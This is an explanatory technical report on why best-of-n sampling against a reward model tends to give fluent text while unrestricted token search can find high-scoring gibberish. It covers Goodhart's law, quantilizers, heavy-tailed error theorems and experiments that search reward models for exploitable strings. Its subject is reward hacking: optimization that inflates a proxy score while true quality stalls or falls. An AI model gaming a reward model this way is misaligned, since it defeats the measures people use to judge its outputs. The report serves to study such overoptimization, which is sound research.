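# Why choosing among samples gives fluent text and unrestricted search against a reward model gives gibberish

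## Two ways to find a text that scores well

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate answers. The estimate is imperfect, and how badly it misleads depends on how the high-scoring text was found. Picking the highest-scoring of a few answers sampled from a language model usually gives readable text, but searching through arbitrary strings for the highest score can produce nonsense that the reward model rates above good prose.

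In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips because he is nervous about his first real date the next day, a half-hour bicycle ride to the beach. One model's summary covered the date with a girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and the questions of what to bring and what to do.

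Suppose someone wants a better summary than that and has a reward model for summaries. The first procedure is best-of-n, here with n = 16. They give the post to the language model sixteen times, with randomness switched on so that the summaries differ, then score each summary and keep the one with the highest score. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a run of this kind, with sixteen candidates per prompt, up to 2,048 tokens each, and a separate winner for each of twenty reward models. Because all sixteen candidates come from a model that writes summaries, the winner is nearly always a summary too. It may be too long or get a detail wrong, but it will be in English and about the beach.

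The second procedure starts from any string, such as one of those summaries. It tries replacing the first token (a word or piece of a word) with every alternative and keeps whichever replacement raises the score most, without checking whether the result is English. It does the same for each token in turn, then repeats the whole round until no single change helps. For a 48-token text and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one round tries about six million strings.

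Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) carried out the smallest possible version of such a search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer, on ten open-source reward models. For two of the models, both from one developer, the highest-scoring tokens are sensible. One model has "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The other has "freedom" in first place. This second model's lowest scores go mostly to fragments of computer code such as ".assertFalse", but also to "homosexuals", which the researchers attribute to skewed training data.

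So a search that ignores fluency need not end in gibberish. But a one-word question with one-token answers has only about 128,000 or 256,000 candidates, depending on the vocabulary, and many of the best are ordinary words. With 48 tokens and the smaller vocabulary there are roughly 10^245 strings, nearly all of them junk, and a few with unusually high scores are enough to spoil the search. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that outscores answers by GPT-5, though they used reinforcement learning rather than swapping single tokens.

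### Tokens, probabilities and scores

A language model reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiply these probabilities along a text and the product is the probability of the whole text:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

In this way the model defines a probability distribution over strings. In this report, "base model" means the language model that supplies the candidates, whether or not it has had further training after its initial training on raw text.

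The products get small very quickly, so researchers work with natural logarithms, measured in units called nats. A token with probability one in ten has a log-probability of about −2.3 nats. If the tokens in a 48-token summary average that, the whole text has a log-probability of about −110 nats, which is a probability of 10^−48. A text of the same length whose tokens each have probability one in 128,000 has a log-probability of about −564 nats. Both probabilities are tiny, but the rarity of an individual string is a poor guide to whether strings of its kind will turn up.

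A reward model usually starts life as a language model too. Stiennon and colleagues took their summarizer, added a new output layer that produces one number, and trained the result on pairs of summaries in which a human labeler had marked the better one. For a post x, a preferred summary y₊ and a rejected summary y₋, the training loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a labeler prefers the first summary. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. This is the Bradley–Terry model of preference, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, treat it as the canonical way to build a reward model.

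This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, and a score of 40 has no meaning by itself. The loss also constrains the score only through texts that somebody compared. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons, all between summaries of Reddit posts. For a string that resembles none of these summaries, the score is whatever the network's weights happen to produce.

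The score is therefore a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true quality that the labelers were trying to judge. It can be a good stand-in on ordinary text. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. The larger of two reward models they tested scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But the reward model gives too much credit for length. When the improvement also made the summary shorter, its figure fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, where most categories require picking the one right answer out of four, the best reward model averaged 84.1 out of 100.

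Measuring true quality takes a lot of human labor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They could then maximize a proxy's score and measure how the gold score changed without more human labeling.

### What a sampler can return

Strictly speaking, the base model can produce gibberish, so an inability to do so can't explain the difference between the two procedures. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates a number for each token and divides by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so even unrealistic continuations must receive some probability, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. Rounding aside, the support of the base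 model, meaning the set of strings with probability above zero, is therefore every string that fits within the length limit.

Training pushes the model to spread its probability this way. The penalty for a token that occurs in the training text is minus the log of the probability the model gave it, and this penalty goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) accordingly adopts a useful idealization, in which a language model is a mixture of the true distribution of text, which has most of the weight, and a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary.

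Suppose that at each step the thin layer puts 1% of the probability on tokens that do not belong (the figure is only for illustration). A 48-token summary then has a 38% chance of containing at least one stray token, but the chance that all 48 are stray is 10^−96, so sampling will practically never produce pure gibberish.

The sum treats each step as independent, which makes sampling look more reliable than it is. After one stray token, the model has to continue a text unlike anything in its training data, and further strays become more likely. Hewitt and colleagues show an extreme case with a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. After one word from the uniform layer, its output becomes a jumble. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) report a milder case in GPT-2 Large, a model from the same year. When they sampled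 straight from its probabilities to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the text drifted to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. So plain sampling reliably returns fluent text only when the base model is good enough that its tail has little total probability. Selection should then help as well, because unoptimized junk tends to score badly. The random token strings that Zhang and colleagues tried all scored below the GPT-5 answers.

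Gibberish thus stays out of a best-of-16 run because it lies outside the effective support, the strings likely enough to turn up within a given sample budget. These strings have to be considered as a group, because any particular fluent summary has a probability of around 10^−48 and is unlikely to appear in sixteen draws. But the fluent summaries together hold most of the probability, so the draws land among them. Gibberish strings are far more numerous but together hold almost none.

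Many practitioners shrink the support by truncation, which sets some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, divides the softmax inputs by some t below 1, which shifts probability toward the likely tokens but leaves every token possible as long as t is above zero. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation also leaves every token possible.

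Top-p sampling can never produce a string that contains an excluded token, however many samples are drawn. The best-of-16 run with twenty reward models used temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.95, which ruled out a great many strings. The cutoff is rather crude, though. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so a top-p of 0.95 excludes every other continuation. After "The", it allows more than ten thousand words. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability under the true distribution of text, but adds that any such threshold also discards legitimate tokens. The guarantee applies to each token separately, so a long run of barely admissible tokens can still make a very odd text.

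### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, two of which apply directly to selection by score.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals true quality plus an independent random error, so the candidate with the highest proxy score probably has both good quality and a positive error. Gao and colleagues show that when both parts are normally distributed, the share of any proxy gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If both variances are 1, the best of sixteen samples by proxy score has, on average, a proxy score 2.5 above the mean and a true quality 1.25 above the mean.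 Selecting by true quality would give 1.77. Selecting by the proxy is still better on average than taking a single sample, and in this model choosing from more samples never lowers the expected quality.

Extremal Goodhart is worse than independent normal noise because it can make true quality fall while the proxy keeps rising. It occurs when a proxy tracked quality well over the range where it was fitted, but selection pushes outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. The fitted relationship may have been a simplification that only worked within the range, or the world may behave differently outside it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Gao and colleagues give an example from reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit. Stiennon and colleagues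 guarded against this kind of failure in their reinforcement learning by penalizing the trained model for drifting from the original summarizer, partly to keep its outputs close to the reward model's training data.

As a first approximation, the two procedures seem to match the two failures. Best-of-16 stays among typical outputs and suffers mainly from noise, while token-by-token search leaves them and runs into extremal Goodhart, where the text is so unusual that the score no longer means anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, makes much the same point about optimization in general. Typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and optimizing too hard leads away from them. But readable text is not necessarily safe. A flawlessly written four-thousand-word answer to a yes-or-no question may still lie far outside the range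 where the score was meaningful. Best-of-n can select such a fluent failure, a readable text whose proxy reward overstates its quality, if it draws enough samples to find one.

There is also nothing special about sixteen samples. If one samples at temperature 1 with no truncation and lets n grow without limit, every string within the length limit eventually appears, and best-of-n selects the highest-scoring string there is, which is also the target of the unrestricted search. On this view, best-of-n is a very slow version of the same search, and it returns fluent text because people stop early, not because of anything about sampling itself. However, sixteen draws can make no string more than sixteen times as likely as it was under the base model, and if high-scoring gibberish is rare enough, best-of-n may return fluent text at any n that anyone could practically use. With truncation, the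 eventual winner is instead the best-scoring string that the truncated sampler allows, which may or may not be nonsense.

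## What theory says a sample budget can reach

Best-of-n can only return a response that the base model has already produced. This limits what selection can do, whatever scores the reward model gives. Let E be any set of responses, such as all gibberish or all answers longer than a thousand words, and let p be the probability that one sample from the base model falls in E. The winner can be in E only if at least one of the n samples is. One sample misses E with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

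P(winner in E) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

If the base model writes gibberish once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns gibberish at most sixteen times in a million, even if the reward model scores gibberish highest. In that worst case, a single piece of gibberish among the samples is enough to win, so if each of n samples is gibberish with probability p, the exact probability of returning gibberish is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The upper bound np is close to this when np is well below 1. At a million samples, np equals 1, which is no constraint on a probability, while the exact formula gives 63%.

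E can also be a single string, which is why sixteen draws can make no string more than sixteen times as likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out the exact probability of each string. Suppose no two strings have the same score. For a given string y, let F be the probability that a sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability

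F^n − (F⁻)^n

because all n samples have to score no higher than y, and at least one of them has to be y. When y is rare, this comes to about n × F^(n−1) times its probability under the base model. With sixteen samples, the very top scorer becomes sixteen times as likely as before. A string at the 99th percentile of scores becomes about fourteen times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile about three times. A string at the median becomes some two thousand times less likely. So best-of-16 does most of its work by discarding mediocre responses, and its boost to any good one is modest.

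### How far selection moves the model

Researchers usually describe the effect of selection with the KL divergence. To compute it, take the outputs of the new distribution and average the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its probability under the base model. For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from averaging the logarithm of the boost factor over possible winners. If the winner is at percentile u of the base model's scores, selection has multiplied its probability by n × u^(n−1), and the logarithm of that is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the largest of n random percentiles, log u averages −1/n, so the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 12.8 for best-of-a-million.

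Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used this formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. The derivation treats percentiles as continuous, which in effect assumes that the same string never turns up twice. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a reward that favors 1. Drawing more samples can at most double the probability of a 1, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The two outputs have different rewards, so the equality can fail even when the reward has no ties.

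The correction hardly matters for long answers. The formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely string, and δ is normally tiny for a 48-token summary. The correction does matter for prompts with one obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula already noticeably too high at about twenty samples from a nine-billion-parameter model. The error is harmless because it only overstates how far best-of-n has moved from the original model.

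KL is also an average, so it can be small even when a procedure makes a rare output vastly more likely than it was under the base model. For example, the 48-token junk string from earlier has a log-probability of −564 nats. A model that printed this string one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaved exactly like the base model, would have a KL of about 5.6 nats, which is less than that of best-of-1,000. Yet best-of-1,000 returns the string with probability at most 10^−242. Two procedures with the same KL can therefore produce very different amounts of gibberish. The np bound limits how much best-of-n can raise the probability of any individual string, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such limit.

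### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor reached a similar guarantee while asking how to build an agent that pursues an imperfect goal without going to extremes. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes her proposal. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1) in proportion to their base probabilities.

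Picking from the top 10% makes each of those actions ten times as likely as before and gives all others probability zero. So no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Now let c be any cost that is never negative. Its expected value is a sum of probabilities times costs, and if no probability rises by more than 1/q, neither does the sum:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

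The designer does not need to know what the cost is. It could be the damage from a market crash that nobody thought to mention in the goal. As long as the base distribution rarely causes crashes, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times as much crash damage as the base distribution does. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no strategy with this kind of guarantee does better than quantilizing.

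The same argument works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Setting the cost to 1 for gibberish and 0 for everything else gives the np bound again. But a 1/16-quantilizer always returns a response from the top sixteenth of the base model's responses, while best-of-16 returns one from below it about 36% of the time, when all sixteen draws miss. One can build a quantilizer by drawing responses until one clears a fixed threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a sixteenth of responses clear the threshold, this also takes sixteen draws on average. The quantilizer beats a random base-model response on proxy reward 97% of the time, against 94% for best-of-16, but its KL from the base model is much larger, at 2.8 nats against 1.8.

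The cost can also be defined as the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. Suppose this averages 0.1 points on ordinary samples. The reward model can then overrate the winners of best-of-16 by at most 1.6 points on average. For best-of-1,000 the limit is 100 points, which is too high to matter for most reward models. The guarantee weakens as n grows, and it also depends on the quality of the base distribution. If a base model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred samples, the guarantee offers no useful protection for best-of-100. MIRI lists this dependence as a weakness of quantilizers, along with poor behavior in repeated games and in cases where ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

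### Counting the gibberish

Whether a sample budget can reach gibberish depends on the total probability of gibberish. The figures in this example are illustrative.

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 possible answers that are 20 tokens long. If the base model's entropy (its average uncertainty) is 3 nats per token, it has about e^60, or 10^26, typical outputs of that length, each with a probability of about 10^−26. Typical text is therefore about one string in 10^76.

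Suppose the reward model is so good at recognizing gibberish that only one gibberish string in 10^20 scores higher than the best readable answer. Someone who tested the reward model on random strings would never come across one. But there would still be 10^82 of them, vastly more than there are typical texts, and an unrestricted search that searches well enough will return gibberish.

For the sampler, assume as before that each step puts 1% of the probability on tokens that do not belong. Strings made entirely of such tokens then have a total probability of 10^−40, spread over about 10^102 strings, so each has a probability of about 10^−142. Any of the 10^82 high-scoring gibberish strings would do for best-of-n, so the margin of safety depends on their combined probability, which is 10^−60. With a billion samples, the chance of drawing even one of them is at most 10^−51.

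This calculation again treats the steps as independent, although one stray token makes the next more likely. If the first token has a 1% chance of being stray, and each later one has a 50% chance once the text has gone wrong, a fully derailed answer has a probability of about 2 × 10^−8 rather than 10^−40. If high-scoring answers made up the same tiny share of derailed ones, their total probability would be about 2 × 10^−28. That share is also a guess, because the junk that a language model produces when it derails tends to be loops and fragments of familiar text, which a reward model may score quite differently from tokens drawn at random.

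A more practical worry is that a high score may not require twenty strange tokens, because a reward model might respond strongly to one odd token at the end of an otherwise normal answer. The table compares three made-up cases where the odd strings outscore everything else.

| What earns the high score | Total probability under the base model | Chance that best-of-16 returns it | Samples needed for an even chance |
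|---|---|---|---|
| One stray token at the end, of which 1 in 1,000 works | 10^−5 | 0.016% | 69,000 |
| Three stray tokens at the end, of which 1 triple in a million works | 10^−12 | 1.6 × 10^−11 | 7 × 10^11 |
| Twenty stray tokens, of which 1 string in 10^20 works | 10^−60 | 1.6 × 10^−59 | 7 × 10^59 |

If a reward model has weaknesses of every kind, a growing sample budget will reach the ones in nearly normal text long before it reaches the ones in gibberish. An answer with one odd token at the end, for example, is still readable.

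Selecting a token with a probability of one in 128,000 takes 11.8 nats, and a billion samples provide 20.7 nats, the logarithm of a billion. That is enough to find one such token at a given position, but the chance of finding a specified pair is only about 6%. The token-by-token search described earlier scores only about six million strings in its first round. It can still replace all 48 tokens in that round because, unlike independent sampling, it keeps each improvement before trying the next position.

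If n grows without limit, none of these distances matter. Without truncation, the highest-scoring string has some positive probability ε, so best-of-n selects it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which tends to 1.

As n grows, best-of-n can appear stable long before it reaches the rarest outputs. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible outputs, in which the best has a probability of 10^−4 and the other four share the rest equally. After a few dozen samples, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best output, and its KL stays near 1.4 nats for a long stretch. The rare output starts to turn up only as n approaches ten thousand, and the KL then climbs toward 9.2 nats. A reward model's worst mistake could be just as rare, and someone who had tested every budget up to a few hundred would see no sign of it.

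Best-of-n returns a response from roughly the top 1/n of what the base model writes, as ranked by the reward model. For realistic n, this slice probably contains almost no pure gibberish, though it may not contain good answers.

### When the errors are in readable text

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. They study what happens to V among responses selected for increasingly high U. The answer depends mainly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

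A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial losses are a standard example, since a single crash can outweigh years of ordinary days. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and values far from its mean almost never occur. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is very large and the other is ordinary.

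One of their models of selection conditions on the proxy reward exceeding a threshold t and lets t rise. This is the quantilizer with q shrinking toward zero, so it closely resembles best-of-n with n growing. Two theorems describe the limit, and both assume that V and X are independent.

- With light-tailed error, the average true quality of the selected responses grows without bound. The theorem requires that V have a finite mean and no upper limit. It also requires the error's tail to fall faster than any exponential: the probability that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, must go to zero. Normally distributed error meets this condition.
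- With heavy-tailed error, the average true quality of the selected responses returns to the base model's average. Here V must have a finite mean, and X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. The tail of V must also be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t: for some power p greater than 1, t^p times the probability that V exceeds t, divided by the probability that X does, must go to zero.

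In the heavy-tailed case, extreme selection finds large errors and leaves average quality where it started. For example, suppose quality is standard normal, so that the base model averages 0, and the error is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. True quality then averages about 1.3 among the top tenth of responses by proxy reward, about 0.3 among the top thousandth, and about 0.03 among the top millionth. The proxy reward rises throughout, so someone who looked only at the scores would think that selection was working better and better. Nothing in this example is gibberish or even unusual text.

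Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for training with a KL penalty. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty shrinks to zero. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, however, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. One such policy raises the total probability of responses that score above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses each score more than t, so together they add about c to the average reward. The KL is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises. This construction doesn't require independence. It also doesn't prove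 that training will find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are one family among many that do well on the objective.

No reward model can be strictly heavy-tailed on texts of limited length, because there are finitely many such texts and so their scores have a maximum. The theorems can still describe a reward model well over the range that matters if its errors get large enough and thin out slowly enough within that range. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and found that a reward model's scores for them looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Their token-level search of the same reward model also suggested light tails. A sample of that size is informative about the top ten-thousandth of responses at best, so the distribution of scores among the top millionth remains open.

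A reward model's error probably depends on the quality of the answer, which makes light tails less reassuring than they would be if the two were independent. Gao and colleagues observed quality falling as the proxy reward rose, which shouldn't happen if error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation, though they allow that better search might reveal heavy tails, or that the reward models in Gao's experiment had heavier tails than the open ones they examined. Dependence can arise when a reward model overvalues length, because its errors are then largest on the longest answers, and padding makes an answer worse.

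Kwa and colleagues show that independence can't be replaced with the weaker assumption that error averages zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality is standard normal. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with variance 4, and all others have no error. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But a response scored without error needs a quality of 20 to score 20, while a middling response can reach that score through a large error, which is far more likely. So under hard selection nearly all the winners are middling. The paper gives their limiting quality as 0, but it should be 1, because responses near the top of the middle band need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either limit, quality stops improving while the proxy reward keeps rising.

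### Coverage and average error

In practice, nobody knows the tail of a reward model's error, but developers can estimate its average error on typical responses. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask what response quality one can guarantee by selecting among samples when one knows only this average.

They measure the reward model's error ε as the root mean square difference between proxy reward and true quality over samples from the base model. They then imagine a better model, the comparator, and ask how far the selected responses fall short of it in average true quality. The shortfall depends on coverage, which describes how well the base model's samples represent the comparator's. To compute it, take the comparator's responses and average the ratio of their probability under the comparator to their probability under the base model:

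C = average over the comparator's responses of (comparator probability / base probability)

If the comparator is the base model restricted to its best 1% of answers, each of those answers is 100 times as likely as under the base model, so C = 100. A low C is good because it means the comparator's answers are already common among the base model's samples. If the comparator writes answers that the base model almost never produces, C is huge and no reasonable number of samples will match the comparator.

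For rewards between 0 and 1, and enough samples relative to C, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + √n × ε

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. C/n is the cost of drawing too few samples to find a response as good as the comparator's, and it shrinks as n grows. The other part, √n × ε, is the cost of trusting the reward model, and it grows. It comes from the same fact as the np bound. Best-of-n multiplies no response's probability by more than n, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error among its winners is then at most √n times ε.

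With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, for example, the simplified bound is lowest at about 160 samples, where it allows a shortfall of 0.19. With 16 samples it allows 0.67, nearly all of it from the risk of missing the good answers. With 10,000 samples it allows a shortfall of 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing.

A growing upper bound doesn't prove that performance gets worse, so Huang and colleagues also prove that for any given error and any reasonably large n, there are cases in which the loss really is about √n × ε, up to logarithmic factors, even with good coverage. Suppose, for example, that a reward model is exactly right on 9,999 out of every 10,000 responses and gives the maximum score only to the remaining one, which is worthless. The root mean square error is only 0.01 because the bad responses are rare, but the chance of drawing at least one of them grows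 with n. Best-of-100 returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-100,000 practically always does.

These are worst cases, and a real reward model's errors may be less harmful. If its errors were no larger on rare high-scoring samples than elsewhere, best-of-n would do much better than the bound. But a developer can't tell from the average error whether that is true. Reward models learn from typical text, so they are probably less accurate on the most extreme thousandth of samples.

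Huang and colleagues also conclude that best-of-n is suboptimal even with the ideal n. No method that only draws and scores samples can guarantee a shortfall much below √C × ε, and they describe a more elaborate method that achieves this. Best-of-n in general guarantees only about ε^(2/3), which is considerably worse for small errors. It matches the better rate under a stricter condition, that the ratio of a response's probability under the comparator to its probability under the base model is at most moderate for every response. They expect this condition to fail often, because a ratio that is moderate on average can be exponentially large for particular responses.

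In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion by questioning what the theory should measure. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. The two argue that the numerical value of a reward means little. Doubling every score doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, but it changes the root mean square error, so a reward model that was exactly right would now count as inaccurate. Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of responses, and people usually evaluate the results by comparison too. Sriraman and Block therefore replace average true quality with the win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a fresh sample from the base model, with ties counting half. They also replace the squared error with a pairwise error ε′, roughly the probability that the reward model ranks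 two random samples from the base model in the wrong order.

The measure of coverage changes as well. For a factor M, Sriraman and Block compute how much of the comparator's probability would remain out of reach if one could multiply the base model's probabilities by at most M. If the comparator makes no response more than M times as likely, nothing remains. With best-of-n this fits naturally, since n is just such a limit on the factor. Their bound on the shortfall in win rate is, again without constants and logarithmic factors,

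n × ε′ + (the part of the comparator out of reach at a factor of n)

They also prove that no other method based on drawing and scoring samples can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall, so best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they measure quality differently. The hard cases for average quality rely on rare responses whose true rewards are far from the reward model's scores, and the average reflects the full size of that gap. The win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as a slightly inferior one, as a single lost comparison. That seems reasonable for choosing between two styles of summary, but it makes the win rate a poor guide where one terrible answer outweighs many small improvements, as it would in medical advice.

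At large n the change of measure makes little difference. In the example with one worthless response in 10,000, the pairwise error is about 0.0002. Best-of-100 wins about 98% of comparisons against a fresh sample, but best-of-10,000 wins only about 37%, which is worse than not selecting at all. Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-n can still fail in this way. They propose a variant that picks at random from the top 1/M of the samples and keeps M fixed as n grows, which effectively makes it a quantilizer. Extra samples then improve the estimate of where the top 1/M begins without pushing the selection further into the tail.

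Neither analysis gives the n at which the decline begins for a particular model and prompt. Huang and colleagues remark that this n may be impossible to know in practice, and the np bound shows why testing on ordinary samples isn't enough to find it. If one response in 100,000 is badly overrated, a developer who checks the reward model on 10,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of seeing one, while best-of-100,000 has a 63% chance of returning one.

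## Experiments that search a reward model without a fluency constraint

The last section used made-up figures to count high-scoring gibberish. Several groups have looked for it in real reward models, using methods that ignore whether a text is readable. Depending on the model and the method, they found ungrammatical greetings about love, strings of "Therefore" and "Thus", jumbled multilingual text that scores far above GPT-5's answers, or very little high-scoring gibberish.

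### Choosing swaps by gradient

Trying every swap, as in the search described earlier, takes about six million scorings per round for a 48-token text. Researchers usually shorten the work with the reward model's gradient. A neural network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculus gives the slope of the score with respect to each of those numbers. If gᵢ is the list of slopes at position i, the effect of a swap there is roughly

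estimated gain = gᵢ · (vector of the new token − vector of the old token)

One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the slopes, so estimating the effects of all six million swaps takes little additional compute. These estimates are crude because a slope describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The program therefore computes the actual scores for a shortlist of promising swaps, keeps the best, computes new slopes and repeats the process.

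This procedure doesn't use the base model's probability, so a swap that turns "beach" into ".assertFalse" is penalized only by whatever the reward model deducts for it. Suppose that at each position 100 of the 128,000 tokens would leave the sentence readable (a guess, for illustration). Then more than 99.9% of the available swaps damage the text, and the search picks a damaging swap as soon as one outscores all the harmless ones. The next round starts from the damaged text, with no fluency constraint to steer it back to readable English.

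How quickly this happens depends on how reliably the reward model gives low scores to bad English. Christian and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search on the smallest of their ten reward models, which has two billion parameters. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the highest-scoring single-token answer is "LOVE", at 4.6. The best three-token answer the search found scored 9.4. It was the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it (the mark-up for bold type) and a full stop after it. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a gap this large means that labelers would prefer the longer answer to "LOVE" more than 99% of the time. That is hard to believe, so a good part of the gain is probably error, even though the answer makes sense.

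For longer strings, the researchers stopped asking for a single word and asked about the best thing ever. Starting from a row of x's, the search produced a text praising authentic love that scores 9.7 and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" They also started the search from three grammatical sentences saying that there is no best thing because everyone has their own preferences. The result still calls the matter subjective, but it ends in "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". When they asked about the worst thing ever, one winning string included "This famous response WINS!"

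A reader can tell what all of these strings are about, although hardly any of the text is grammatical. When the researchers searched for the lowest score instead, they found real gibberish, with runs of code fragments such as "invokingState" scoring around −17. So without the fluency constraint, this model's highest-scoring strings lost their grammar but kept most of their meaning. The evidence is a handful of runs on one small model, though, and the researchers say they had limited computing power. The long strings scored hardly higher than the three-token ones. Although the questions differed slightly, this may well mean that the search got stuck early and missed worse text with a higher score.

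### How improbable the winning strings are

The number of samples best-of-n would need to find such a string depends on the string's probability under a base model. Kwa and colleagues provide the figures for Starling 7B, a reward model released in 2023. They ran a faster variant of gradient-guided search for eight hours on one graphics processor, and their best string scored 2.24. For comparison, they had a Llama 2 chat model write texts of up to 133 tokens after five random opening tokens. The paper gives the average score of these texts as 0.33, but its own arithmetic is consistent only with −0.33.

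The same Llama model gave the winning string a log-probability of about −1,340 nats. Dividing by 2.303, the natural logarithm of ten, turns this into a power of ten:

1,340 / 2.303 ≈ 582, so p ≈ 10^−582

On average, then, someone sampling from Llama would have to draw about 10^582 texts before this one appeared. By the np bound, the chance that best-of-a-billion returns it is at most 10^−573. The log-probability averages about −10 nats per token over the string's 133 tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would give nearly the same figure, so the string is close to noise under Llama.

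The figure of 10^582 describes how improbable this one string is. Other texts that score 2.24, some of them perhaps readable, may be far more common. Kwa and colleagues make a fairer comparison using KL divergence. A model that printed the string one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and an average reward only 0.026 higher. With the same 13.35 nats, a model could instead always answer from the highest-scoring 1/630,000 of Llama's own texts, which they say raises the reward far more. The nonsense this search found for Starling was therefore an inefficient way to raise the reward, since it was extremely improbable and scored only slightly better than ordinary text.

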